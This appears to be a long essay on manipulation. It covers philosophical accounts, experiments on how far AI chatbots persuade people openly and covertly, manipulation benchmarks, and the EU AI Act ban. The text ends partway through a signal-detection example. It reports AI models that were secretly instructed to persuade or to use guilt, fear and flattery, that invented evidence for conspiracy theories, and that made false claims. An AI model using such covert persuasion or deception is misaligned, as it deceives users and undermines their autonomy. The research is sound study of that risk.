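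Iago's treatment of Othello has nearly all of these features. A nagging teenager acts for his own sake and wears down his parent's resistance, but he hides nothing and has no grand plan. Cohen thinks a metaphor unites the features. We describe an influence as manipulation when it seems like operating a person as one would operate a machine. Cohen therefore doesn't count every lie as manipulation. A grumpy man who falsely tells a stranger that he doesn't know the way to the market, just to avoid a conversation, deceives the stranger without needing to understand or steer him.

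The cluster view explains why people agree about Iago and argue about interview suits, but it is less helpful for settling the argument. Cohen says we recognise manipulation by a kind of perception, but two people who perceive a case differently have little more to say to each other. To get around this, Barnhill suggested in 2022 that we identify the feature that bothers people and ask whether it is a problem. A hospital could then decide whether surgeons should quote both figures without first agreeing on what manipulation is.

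### Choosing a frame when some frame is unavoidable

Two hypothetical surgeons always quote the survival rate. One thinks patients panic when they hear death rates and wants them to see the risk in proportion. The other has noticed that patients agree to surgery more readily when they hear the survival rate, and he wants to fill his operating list. The table shows how the main tests apply to them.

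| Test | Wants to correct excessive fear | Wants more patients to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake by the surgeon's own standard | Not manipulation | Manipulation if he thinks the figure reassures them too much |
| Gorin's reason-tracking | Manipulation | Manipulation |
| Klenk's indifference | Not manipulation | Manipulation |
| Truth-asymmetry | Fails, because it works for bad operations too | Fails for the same reason |
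| Pressure | Not manipulation | Not manipulation |

Both surgeons could reply that some frame is unavoidable, since even if they give both rates, one has to come first. But that doesn't excuse misusing the frame, just as unavoidable bumping on a crowded train doesn't excuse a deliberate shove.

Not every deliberate choice is a misuse, though. A passenger who is about to lose his balance may choose to fall against a sturdy young man rather than a frail old one, and we would think better of him for it. So the surgeon's reason for choosing a frame matters, and the first surgeon has a much better reason than the second. He still takes a risk, because a patient who wasn't panicking may come away too confident. Quoting both rates would help, since people who saw both frames in Druckman's experiments were much less affected by either. The surgeon would still have to say one rate first, but the order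 would matter much less.

Cafeterias raise the same question with less at stake. Noggle thinks putting salad at eye level is trickery because it draws attention to something irrelevant to the choice. Cohen replies that someone with a short lunch break does nothing wrong by taking the food in front of them. That seems right for lunch, but a patient choosing an operation has more reason to consider more than whatever is presented first.

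### Why manipulation is wrong, when it is

Even philosophers who accept that manipulation is sometimes justified disagree about what makes it wrong in the cases where it is wrong. Harm can't be the whole explanation, because Tonya was better off when Irving manipulated her into staying away from her abusive partner.

People often object to manipulation because it undermines autonomy, a person's ability to run her own life. But Irving's manipulation helps Tonya keep to a decision she made freely, and a teacher might manipulate a student into taking a course that gives her more careers to choose from. Defenders of the autonomy objection can reply that both manipulators reduce someone's autonomy briefly but increase it overall. That would explain why their actions seem justified and why an honest method would have been better. This reply won't satisfy anyone who thinks it's wrong to override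 people's autonomy now to give them more later.

Sarah Buss challenged the link with autonomy more directly in 2005. She argued first that manipulators don't take away their targets' choices and usually depend on them to choose. She also denied that an autonomous person would always reject manipulation. Courtship, for example, often involves hiding one's faults or pretending to be less keen than one is, and many people would not want to do without these tactics. Defenders of autonomy can accept the courtship example and say that such manipulation isn't wrong. They can answer the first argument that a false belief can stop people from getting what they have chosen to pursue. Othello makes his own decision, but he would not have made it if he had known the truth.

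Another explanation, drawn from Immanuel Kant, is that manipulators treat people as things. In Renzo's version, they use a person's reasoning to serve the manipulators' own ends. He applies this even to kind manipulators, who impose the aim of making someone happy without leaving that person free to decide whether and how to pursue it. In *Manipulation and Respect for Persons* (2025), Cohen rejects the claim that manipulation necessarily shows disrespect. Noggle argues more simply that manipulation is bad because mistakes are bad. But people often feel violated when they discover that a friend has manipulated them, and they don't usually feel violated by an ordinary mistake.

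Sophie Gibert argued in 2023 that manipulation isn't wrong in itself, and that when it is wrong, the manipulator has infringed some other right. The surgeon who wants to fill his operating list, for example, may infringe his patients' right to informed consent. But in other cases such a right is hard to find. A friend who guilt-trips you into going to his party may have wronged you, but it is hard to say which right he infringed. Inventing a right against guilt trips would concede that the manipulation itself was the problem. Gibert's view works better in medicine, where patients already have recognised rights and a court can ask whether a doctor respected them without having to define manipulation.

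## How far conversational AI changes beliefs, openly and unnoticed

Human persuaders differ in skill, knowledge and motive, which makes it hard to test what their influence depends on. With AI, researchers can give thousands of people the same persuader and change one instruction at a time, such as whether to hide its purpose or whether to stick to accurate claims. Their experiments have found that AI is very persuasive when it argues openly and much less so when it has to make its case covertly during everyday use.

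### Open argument

The experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a partner who argued for it, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes. Participants could see that their partner was making a case, but the researchers did not tell them whether it was a person or an AI model.

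The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinions, compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

| Persuader | Average change | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
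| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

After allowing for chance, the researchers found no individual member of the public or debater who did better than AI's average.

They then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. This made no clear difference to how persuasive they were, and AI still led by 4.1 points. The debaters' messages had averaged 54 words and taken about a minute and a half to write, while AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of error of less than two points.

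The limit also cut the number of checkable claims the AI made in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive they were. But this doesn't prove that people weighed every claim. A longer list is more likely to include an argument that appeals to a particular reader, and some readers may take its length as a sign of a strong case.

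Most of the effect had faded when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, a remainder that could be chance. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and professional canvassers by 7, but neither had a detectable effect on a new gift about four and a half months later.

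### More facts, less accuracy

A larger project had already linked claims to persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with AI models instructed to use one of eight strategies. Giving plenty of facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to the user's moral values did worse than that basic instruction. Tailoring the argument to what the model knew about the user, which many people fear, added less than half a point.

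The extra claims were less accurate. When told to rely on information, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate. With other strategies it made fewer than ten, and 78% were accurate. The number of false claims in a typical conversation therefore rose from about two to more than nine.

The falsehoods don't seem to explain why people were persuaded. When the researchers told another model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The falsehoods more likely arose because a model that tries to supply as many facts as possible runs out of accurate ones.

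People are bad at noticing when a persuader's claims are false. In the experiments with the debaters, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants felt their partner had lied or made things up. You can know that someone is trying to persuade you and still not know which of their claims to doubt. Hackenburg and colleagues' conversations lasted about nine minutes on average, and a reader who meets 25 claims in that time has little chance to ask what the persuader left out.

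All these people were paid to take part. Hackenburg and colleagues doubted whether many people would choose to have such long and demanding political discussions with a chatbot in ordinary life.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated topics. Users noticed at once. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what a company could achieve with subtler persuasion.

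Researchers built a chatbot with the usual features, such as web search and voice, and recruited registered voters from three American states to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 people used a version with secret instructions about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. Once per conversation at most, if there was a natural opening, the chatbot was to add one or two sentences arguing against the user's existing opinion.

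The other two groups used the ordinary chatbot. At the end, 632 of them had one conversation with a chatbot that openly challenged their view of basic income, and the remaining 1,106 were the control group. The table compares the effects of hidden and open persuasion.

| Outcome | Hidden, over eight weeks | Open, in one conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion of basic income | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
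| The same change on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Support in an imaginary vote | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Feeling that the chatbot was trying to persuade | 0.13 SD | 1.55 SD |
| Feeling that the chatbot was biased | 0.12 SD | 1.28 SD |

The open conversation would move someone from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 64th, and the hidden persuasion would move them to the 51st. The hidden effect was barely statistically significant, and the difference of one percentage point in the hypothetical vote could easily be due to chance. Weekly surveys during the eight weeks showed no clear effect and no sign of one building up.

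Hiding the purpose gained the persuader little. The hidden version had about a tenth of the effect of the open conversation and aroused about a twelfth of the suspicion. Its users trusted the chatbot as much as other people did, but they were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Their suspicion rose by an average of 0.13 points on a five-point scale, but this average isn't enough to determine how many people recognized the hidden purpose. The same average would result if about one user in eight moved up by one point and nobody else changed.

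### Why the hidden effect was so small

Velez and colleagues had expected almost everyone in the hidden group to encounter basic income, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to every user's daily news and suggested economic topics on the home page. Even so, 40% of the hidden group never saw the chatbot mention basic income.

This explains only part of the gap. Being in the hidden group raised the share of people who saw at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If the whole effect came from those people, it averaged about 0.07 SD per person (0.034/0.51), still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier chats had offered more openings saw more than twice as many arguments but were no more persuaded.

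A passing remark is also a weaker argument than a whole conversation. Sentences naming basic income typically totaled 54 words per conversation in the hidden group, compared with 212 in the open group.

The timing of the surveys probably exaggerated the gap. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, whereas many people in the hidden group had last encountered the topic days or weeks earlier. The hidden effect was about 0.10 SD among people whose conversations offered an opening for the topic within a day of the final survey, but they were not a random selection, so that figure is only suggestive. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the hidden effect was so small. We therefore don't know how much of the open conversation's 0.36 SD effect would have lasted, but AI's effect faded considerably in the experiments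 with debaters.

An earlier test on the same platform avoided the problem of rarity by paying users to discuss social media with the chatbot. The researchers had secretly told the chatbot either to argue that social media benefits mental health or to give a balanced account. The slanted version moved opinions by 0.168 SD compared with the balanced one. The difference was still 0.101 SD after three weeks, but had fallen to 0.03 SD by nine weeks, which could be due to chance.

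Velez and colleagues compare this test with open persuasion because the researchers chose the topic for the users, but nobody told the users that the chatbot was arguing for one side. The researchers did not preregister the test, meaning they did not publish their plan for it in advance, and it used a different topic from the main experiment. Still, it suggests that a chatbot can persuade people while hiding its purpose if they are already discussing the relevant subject.

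### From the experiment to ordinary use

Some features of the main experiment made hidden persuasion easier than usual. Few Americans have firm views on basic income, and it is relevant to everyday conversations about jobs and money. The researchers also paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week. They expect a smaller effect on a more divisive issue or in a prominent election.

Other features of the study made it harder to change participants' beliefs. The researchers deliberately gave the chatbot restrained instructions and did not train it to be persuasive. Such training can increase a chatbot's effect. Participants had used the chatbot for only about four weeks beforehand, and they knew that they were in a study and might see persuasive material. A company could be more forceful or slant many topics at once, but its users would then be more likely to notice.

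Chatbots seldom get a chance to influence how people vote. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic for one week in September 2026, when elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with its chatbot Claude, and politics, public policy or social issues of any kind came up in about 6%. Survey experiments arrange persuasive conversations, so they show how persuasive AI can be, but not how much it persuades people in everyday use. To predict its influence on a population, we also need to know how often such conversations happen and how long their effects last. Even a very small effect could matter in a close election if it reached enough voters.

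### Writing assistants that favour one side

A writing assistant suggests words for whatever the user is already writing, so it doesn't have to wait for a topic to come up. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. Whenever the others paused, they saw text suggested by an AI model that the researchers had set to favour one side.

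The suggestions changed what people thought as well as what they wrote. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those whose assistant favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written unaided. The favourable assistant shifted opinion by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19. On average, people wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves, so they had not simply accepted the suggestions to save effort.

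Few participants noticed the slant. Only 10% of those whose assistant agreed with them denied that its suggestions were balanced and reasonable, compared with 30% of those whose assistant disagreed with them. More may have noticed, because someone can see that a suggestion is one-sided and still find it reasonable. In response to a separate question, about 34% of the first group and 20% of the second said the assistant had inspired or changed their argument.

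Jakesch and colleagues asked people to recall what they had thought before writing. The recalled opinions differed between the groups by 0.14 SD, although random assignment should have made the groups' original opinions similar. The assistant seems to have changed both people's opinions and their memories of their earlier ones. The students who changed their minds about busing in the 1973 experiment also misremembered what they had thought before.

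Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues extended this research in two experiments with 2,582 people, as Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, autocomplete suggestions favouring standardised testing in schools shifted opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% of people who accepted none of the suggested words. The shift was also larger than among people who read the same arguments as a list before writing, so new information can't be the whole explanation.

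The second experiment covered four other topics, including the death penalty and fracking, and measured people's opinions weeks beforehand, so it did not depend on their memories. Opinions again moved towards the assistant's side. According to *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, an earlier version of the study, most participants were unaware of both the bias and its influence on them.

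The researchers warned some people about the bias before they wrote and told others about it immediately afterwards. Neither reduced the effect. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American. Warnings have also done little to reduce anchoring.

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) looked for an explanation by replaying 19 people's writing sessions to them and asking what they had been thinking. Suggestions often arrived before the writers had finished forming their own ideas. They stopped to decide whether they agreed, then built on the suggestion. In the logs of 1,291 sessions, people who had seen suggestions about a particular subject were more likely to write about it, even after the researchers accounted for suggested text that people had accepted directly. The writers felt in full control because they could always change the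 text, but they were choosing among ideas the AI had suggested.

AI assistance can also mislead readers about the writer. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, collected political paragraphs that 2,939 people had written with and without AI, and showed them to 11,091 readers. The writers seemed more competent and more opinionated to readers when they used AI. The writers objected to many of these distortions but still preferred the AI-assisted text after learning about them. In a further test, readers found AI writing more persuasive when it gave a more distorted impression of the writers.

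### Whether AI argument favours the truth

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether conversation with AI favours the truth, as Scott Alexander says logical debate does under ideal conditions. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a chatbot argue for or against it. An automated fact-check rated about nine in ten of the theories false, so if conversation favoured the truth, the chatbot should have changed beliefs more when arguing against them. The table shows the change in belief on a scale from 0 to 100 in the first three experiments.

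| Chatbot | Rise after arguing for the theory | Fall after arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 points | 12.1 points |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 points | 12.9 points |
| Standard GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 points | 11.0 points |

When the AI was not instructed to be accurate, arguing for the truth was no more persuasive on average than arguing against it, but large changes of mind were more often toward the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against a theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

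Participants in the first two experiments thought the chatbot that promoted the theories had stronger arguments than the one that opposed them, and they thought it was no more biased. It may have benefited from agreeing with something they already half believed.

The instruction to be accurate weakened the misleading chatbot in two ways. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it failed to do so and often argued against it, and belief fell by 14 points. In the rest, it argued for the theory but raised belief by only about 7.6 points, 64% of its previous effect. Costello and colleagues emphasise the chatbot's failures to comply, but on these figures the weaker arguments explain slightly more of the drop in its overall effect.

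Even then, the chatbot raised belief using mostly true statements, since only 6% of its claims were clearly false. It could describe real government cover-ups and leave out the evidence against this one. Requiring every claim to be accurate does not ensure a fair selection of claims, and a fact-checker checking each claim separately will find little to correct.

In the fourth experiment, researchers told four of the most advanced models at the time that they could invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory when told to promote it, and lowered belief by 14 points. So AI conversation can favour the truth, but this depends on how developers build the model and what instructions it receives, neither of which the user can easily check.

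These results may not apply to firm believers or firm sceptics, because all the participants began unsure. The false beliefs were also easy to correct. After the first experiment, a chatbot told people who had heard the case for a theory that they had been misled, and it rebutted the false claims. Their belief in the theory fell to about six points below where it had started. But the correction came immediately and the false claims were already known, which seldom happens outside a laboratory.

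People were more cautious about what they would say in public. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a practice social media post and said how likely they would be to post it. After hearing the case against a theory, the share willing to post in support of it fell by 24 percentage points, and the share willing to post against it rose by 22. Hearing the case for a theory raised the share willing to post in support by no more than nine points with any model, and even that could have been chance. If people behave the same way online, the false beliefs a chatbot creates will spread less than its corrections, even when it is equally good at producing both.

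## How the criteria are turned into measurements and rules for AI

Most philosophical accounts of manipulation depend on what the manipulator intends, believes or cares about, but it is far from obvious that a chatbot intends anything. Anyone who wants to test AI systems for manipulation, or to ban manipulation by them, needs something they can observe instead.

### Manipulation without a manipulator

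Suppose the maker of a companion app uses an algorithm to test different goodbye messages and keep whichever one makes people stay longest. The chosen message makes them feel guilty for leaving. We would call this manipulation if a person had chosen the message for that reason, but nobody did, and the algorithm has no concept of guilt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar algorithm and sets out four possible responses to this kind of case.

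One response is to say that manipulation requires no intention or other state of mind. The goodbye message then counts as manipulation, but so might sunny weather that puts shoppers in a spending mood, unless the definition excludes it on other grounds. The opposite response is to require intention and conclude that the app doesn't manipulate anyone. A company could then escape the charge by leaving its choice of tactics to software. A compromise is to say that such systems manipulate people only in a looser sense, or that their influence is "manipulation-like". That may be a fair description, but it leaves open whether we should object to the app as we would to a person.

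The remaining response is to look for a lack of care. On Klenk's account, manipulators don't care whether their methods help people see their reasons, and an algorithm that selects messages only by how long people stay fits that description. Alternatively, we can ask whether the designers took enough care to stop the algorithm from finding manipulative methods. This version is probably the most useful to a regulator, who can inspect what a company tested and what it did with the results. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) similarly suggests that foreseeable harm could stand in for intention, as it does in negligence cases.

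In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) divided manipulation into four parts: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to influence people if changing them would help it score well on whatever its designers reward. For example, a video recommender may score higher if its users' tastes become more predictable. Researchers can look for such incentives by diagramming what affects what, without settling whether the system has a mind. Intent requires more than an incentive, as *Strengthening the EU AI Act* explains, because the system must behave as if it were reasoning or planning about how its actions will serve some objective.

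The guilt-inducing goodbye message clearly meets the first condition and probably not the second. It need not be covert either.

### Counting tactics and measuring changes of mind

The Google DeepMind study *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* measured process harm and outcome harm separately. In March 2026, Canfer Akbulut and colleagues reported nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In each experiment, participants gave an opinion from 0 to 100 on a question such as whether police should use live facial recognition, how to divide an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or which of two invented food supplements they preferred.

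About two-thirds of them then discussed the question with Google's Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges. The researchers secretly gave the model a side to argue for. They also told it to use manipulative tactics in half of these conversations, and not to invent information or deceive anyone in the other half. The remaining participants instead read cards that favoured one side.

To measure the process, the researchers had another AI model check every reply in the public-policy experiments for eight cues:

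- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- false promises
- false urgency or scarcity
- pressure to conform
- maligning another group
- making people doubt the information around them
- making people doubt their own perception

The model used at least one cue in 30.3% of replies when it was instructed to use cues, and in 8.8% when it was given only the hidden goal.

The study measured whether people moved towards the side that the model or the cards favoured. In the table, "switched" means that someone who began on the other side crossed the midpoint, and "became firmer" means that someone who began neutral or in agreement moved at least halfway to the end of the scale.

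| Subject and change | Told to use tactics | Hidden goal only | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy: switched | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Public policy: became firmer | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Finance: switched | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Finance: became firmer | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Health: switched | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Health: became firmer | 59% | 50% | 58% |

On public policy, the model changed more minds than the cards did. Telling it to use tactics made no significant difference, even though it then used them in more than three times as many replies. In finance, the instruction made people more likely to become firmer in their views but not significantly more likely to switch. On health, the instruction affected both outcomes. Without it, the model was no better than the cards at getting people to switch their views on health, and worse at making them firmer.

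The health results may partly reflect the unusually persuasive cards, which the researchers presented as reviews by other users. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health than on the other subjects.

The researchers also offered people a chance to act on their opinions. On public policy, about 40% of people who had talked to either version of the model agreed to sign a petition for its side, compared with 34% of those who had read the cards. In finance, about 61% staked some of a bonus on their chosen investments, compared with 52%. The model had no clear effect on donations to campaign groups or on either of the health actions. The instruction to manipulate did not significantly change what people did in any of these cases.

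Akbulut and colleagues conclude that using more manipulative cues does not necessarily make a model more successful. Their public-policy results support this. But they counted cues only in the public-policy conversations, so we don't know how often the model used them in the health conversations, where the instruction did change minds.

People were less likely to move towards the model's side in conversations that included appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to in conversations that included attacks on another group or doubts about their sources of information. These are only correlations. The model may, for example, have appealed to guilt when people were already resisting. The researchers also did not adjust for the number of comparisons they made.

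Results in India also differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a test in one country may not reliably predict results in another.

### What each measure tests for

Counting cues and measuring belief change can give different verdicts because the cue count depends on the method of influence rather than its effect. Noggle similarly judges an influence by whether it leads people into a mistake. For instance, an appeal to fear counts only if it exaggerates or invents a danger. But the definition of an appeal to guilt has no such condition, so it would cover the father who makes Janice feel guilty about embezzling money, whom Barnhill does not consider a manipulator.

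A test based on hidden purposes would count every conversation as manipulation, including those in which the judge found no cues, because the model always had a concealed goal. The eight cues also leave out framing and one-sided selection of true facts. On public policy, people who talked to the version with only a hidden goal rated it 3.7 out of 5 on average for being balanced and objective, although it argued for one side throughout.

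Belief change doesn't identify manipulation on any of the main philosophical accounts, because honest arguments change beliefs too. The researchers accept this and call their measure "persuasive efficacy". The measure is closest to the view that manipulation is wrong because of the harm it does, but changing someone's mind about high-speed rail isn't obviously a harm. Experimenters can't ethically test for much greater harm, because they would have to induce people to make decisions that seriously damage them.

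The cue count also depends on the judge, so a figure such as 8.8% could change considerably with a different one. The AI judge matched people's labels about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% of the time on difficult ones. When experts labelled a few of the difficult examples, they barely agreed with the AI judge (0.15 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) and agreed with ordinary raters no better than chance (−0.05). We would expect this pattern if Cohen is right that manipulation has clear central cases but no sharp boundary.

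### Two benchmarks with different targets

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) presents PUPPET, a framework centred on hidden purposes. In the study, 1,035 British and American adults asked GPT-4o for everyday advice on subjects such as loneliness or investing. In some conversations the model had a hidden incentive and instructions to use manipulative tactics. The incentive could be harmful, such as making a lonely user dependent on the chatbot, or intended to promote the user's wellbeing. Under PUPPET, influence serving either kind of incentive can count as manipulation, and whether it was wrong is judged separately.

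The researchers then ran several existing manipulation detectors on these conversations. The detectors that looked for particular tactics or for dishonesty had scores that were almost uncorrelated with how far people's opinions moved. Only a general rating of persuasiveness correlated significantly with opinion change, and the correlation was weak (0.14).

AI models did better when asked to predict each person's change of opinion directly, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.46. But even the most accurate predictions were wrong by an average of 14 points on a 100-point scale. Opinions moved by only about 16 points on average, so predicting no change for anyone would have been nearly as accurate.

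*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 1,000 scenarios, each with a four-turn conversation between an AI assistant and another AI model playing the user. Because no humans take part, it doesn't measure whether people change their minds. Another AI model scores the assistant from 0 to 10 on each of 15 strategies, including flattery, fake authority, false urgency and encouraging dependence. The scoring model is given both the assistant's replies and the reasoning it writes before each one, which the simulated user can't see.

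Evaluators can look for intention by reading the reasoning a model writes before it replies. An innocent-looking reply can score highly for manipulation if the model wrote that it planned to make the user less wary. But the written reasoning may not be what produced the reply, just as people are often wrong about what caused their own judgments.

Of the 13 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 had average total manipulation scores above 30 out of 150. Flattery was among the most common strategies, and flat denial of facts never appeared in 13,000 conversations. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 is about as capable as these four models but scored lower, which suggests that more capable models aren't necessarily more manipulative.

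These scores are better for comparing models than for estimating how often real users encounter manipulation. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced their participants with simulated ones, the share of replies with manipulative cues rose from 8.8% to 22.3% for the model with only a hidden goal, and from 30.3% to 64.5% for the model told to use tactics.

The two benchmarks would also classify some cases differently. A chatbot that openly guilt-trips a user into staying could score highly on CogManip, although it has no hidden incentive. A chatbot that secretly steers someone towards seeing more of their friends does have a hidden incentive, but it might use none of the 15 strategies except concealing its aim.

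### The European Union's ban

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits some manipulative AI systems. The Commission's original proposal covered only subliminal techniques, and the European Parliament had it widened. In the final version, quoted in part by Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, the ban applies when:

- a system uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques";
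- their aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
- someone therefore makes a decision they would not otherwise have made;
- the decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban applies even without an intention to manipulate. The word "purposefully" suggests that intent is required, but an unintended effect can meet the second condition. On the report's reading, the guilt-inducing goodbye message could be illegal if it did enough damage. The ban depends on both the method and the outcome, and the outcome test excludes harmless influences.

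The harm threshold also excludes some influences that many people would call manipulation. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* reports that the European Commission's guidelines on the ban list a system that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking as unlikely to cause significant harm. Such a system may do process harm but no outcome harm, like Irving when he manipulates Tonya into staying away from an abusive partner.

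Hidden political persuasion could escape the ban for the same reason. If a company secretly had its chatbot argue for a basic income, as Velez and colleagues did in their experiment, it would be hard to show that any user had suffered significant harm.

Small harms that add up are another difficulty. *Manipulation and the AI Act* points out that an app that keeps someone scrolling may only stop them from doing their laundry that day, but may eventually take up years of their life. The Act's preamble includes harms that accumulate over time, but a regulator would still have to show that the app's techniques caused the loss, and no experimenter can ethically reproduce years of serious harm to test this.

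The guidelines, which the Commission first issued in February 2025, are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority over interpretation. They also leave many difficult questions open. For example, they treat companion apps designed to increase engagement as unlikely to cause significant harm, provided that the apps use no manipulative or deceptive practices. App makers still need to know whether a guilt-inducing goodbye is such a practice.

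The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, but the rules for enforcing it took effect only on 2 August 2026. Companies that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to DigiconAsia. National authorities are responsible for much of the enforcement, and some countries were slow to set them up. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found that in March 2026, seven months after the deadline for naming national contact points, the Commission's list covered only eight of the 27 member states. Before the enforcement rules took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum noted that no cases had yet emerged. Regulators have therefore had little time to show what "significant harm" means in practice.

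According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the Act also requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to address the risk of large-scale harm from several sources, including harmful manipulation. This duty applies even when no particular victim has been identified, so experiments such as Google DeepMind's are more directly useful for it than for Article 5. A developer can measure what its model does before release, whereas the harm needed for a breach of Article 5 usually depends on how someone later uses the model.

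### What developers ask of their models

AI companies also write their own rules. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes how its Claude models should behave. It rules out influence that exploits psychological weaknesses or otherwise bypasses a person's rational agency. Claude may appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. The constitution also includes a version of the disclosure test, under which Claude should suspect that something has gone wrong if it would not be comfortable telling the person how it is influencing them.

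This combines the bypassing test with something close to Noggle's idea of fitting emotions, so it permits a truthful warning about lung cancer and forbids a groundless guilt trip. Unlike Article 5, it doesn't require harm. However, it can miss influence that the model doesn't recognise as influence. If a model has learned in training to agree with people because they rate agreement highly, it may have nothing it would be uncomfortable disclosing. Anthropic warns against sycophancy separately, but the disclosure test would not catch it.

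OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, puts more weight on the purpose behind the influence. In the December 2025 version, OpenAI says that the assistant must not use psychological manipulation, concealment of relevant facts or selective emphasis to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda. Including selective emphasis is important because it covers a misleading choice of true facts, which the eight cues in the DeepMind study do not. But the agenda is often someone else's, as when a shop instructs its chatbot to push the most expensive mattress. The rule doesn't settle that case by itself, so other rules have to limit what businesses can tell the model to do.

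Yue and colleagues tested a simple version of such rules by instructing DeepSeek-V3.2 to give objective and complete information, respect the user's autonomy and avoid emotional intervention. On their 10-point scales, the model's average score for encouraging dependence fell by 1.4 points and its score for emotional blackmail by 1.0, but its scores for vagueness and for concealing its strategy rose. The researchers suggest that the model may just have been expressing itself more cautiously. If a judge can't distinguish caution from evasion, it will have trouble checking whether a model has followed the rules.

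## What helps people recognise manipulation

Rules for developers won't stop every manipulative message, so researchers have also tried to teach people to recognise manipulation. Such training is hard to evaluate because people who have only become more suspicious will also catch more manipulation, but they will reject more honest arguments too.

### Better judgment or more suspicion

Suppose a person flags 60% of manipulative messages and 20% of honest ones before a training course, and 75% and 35% afterwards. If researchers had tested her only on manipulative messages, the course would look like a clear success.

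Signal detection theory, which grew out of studies of radar operators in the Second World War, separates the two things that could have changed. In this theory, every message seems suspicious to some degree, manipulative ones seem more so on average, and a person flags whatever passes her threshold. Her discrimination, written *d*′, is the distance between the averages for the two kinds of message, measured in standard deviations:

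*d*′ = *z*(share of manipulative messages flagged) − *z*(share of honest messages flagged)

Here *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 60% becomes 0.253.

- Before the course: 0.253 − (−0.842) ≈ 1.10
- After the course: 0.674 − (−0.385) ≈ 1.06

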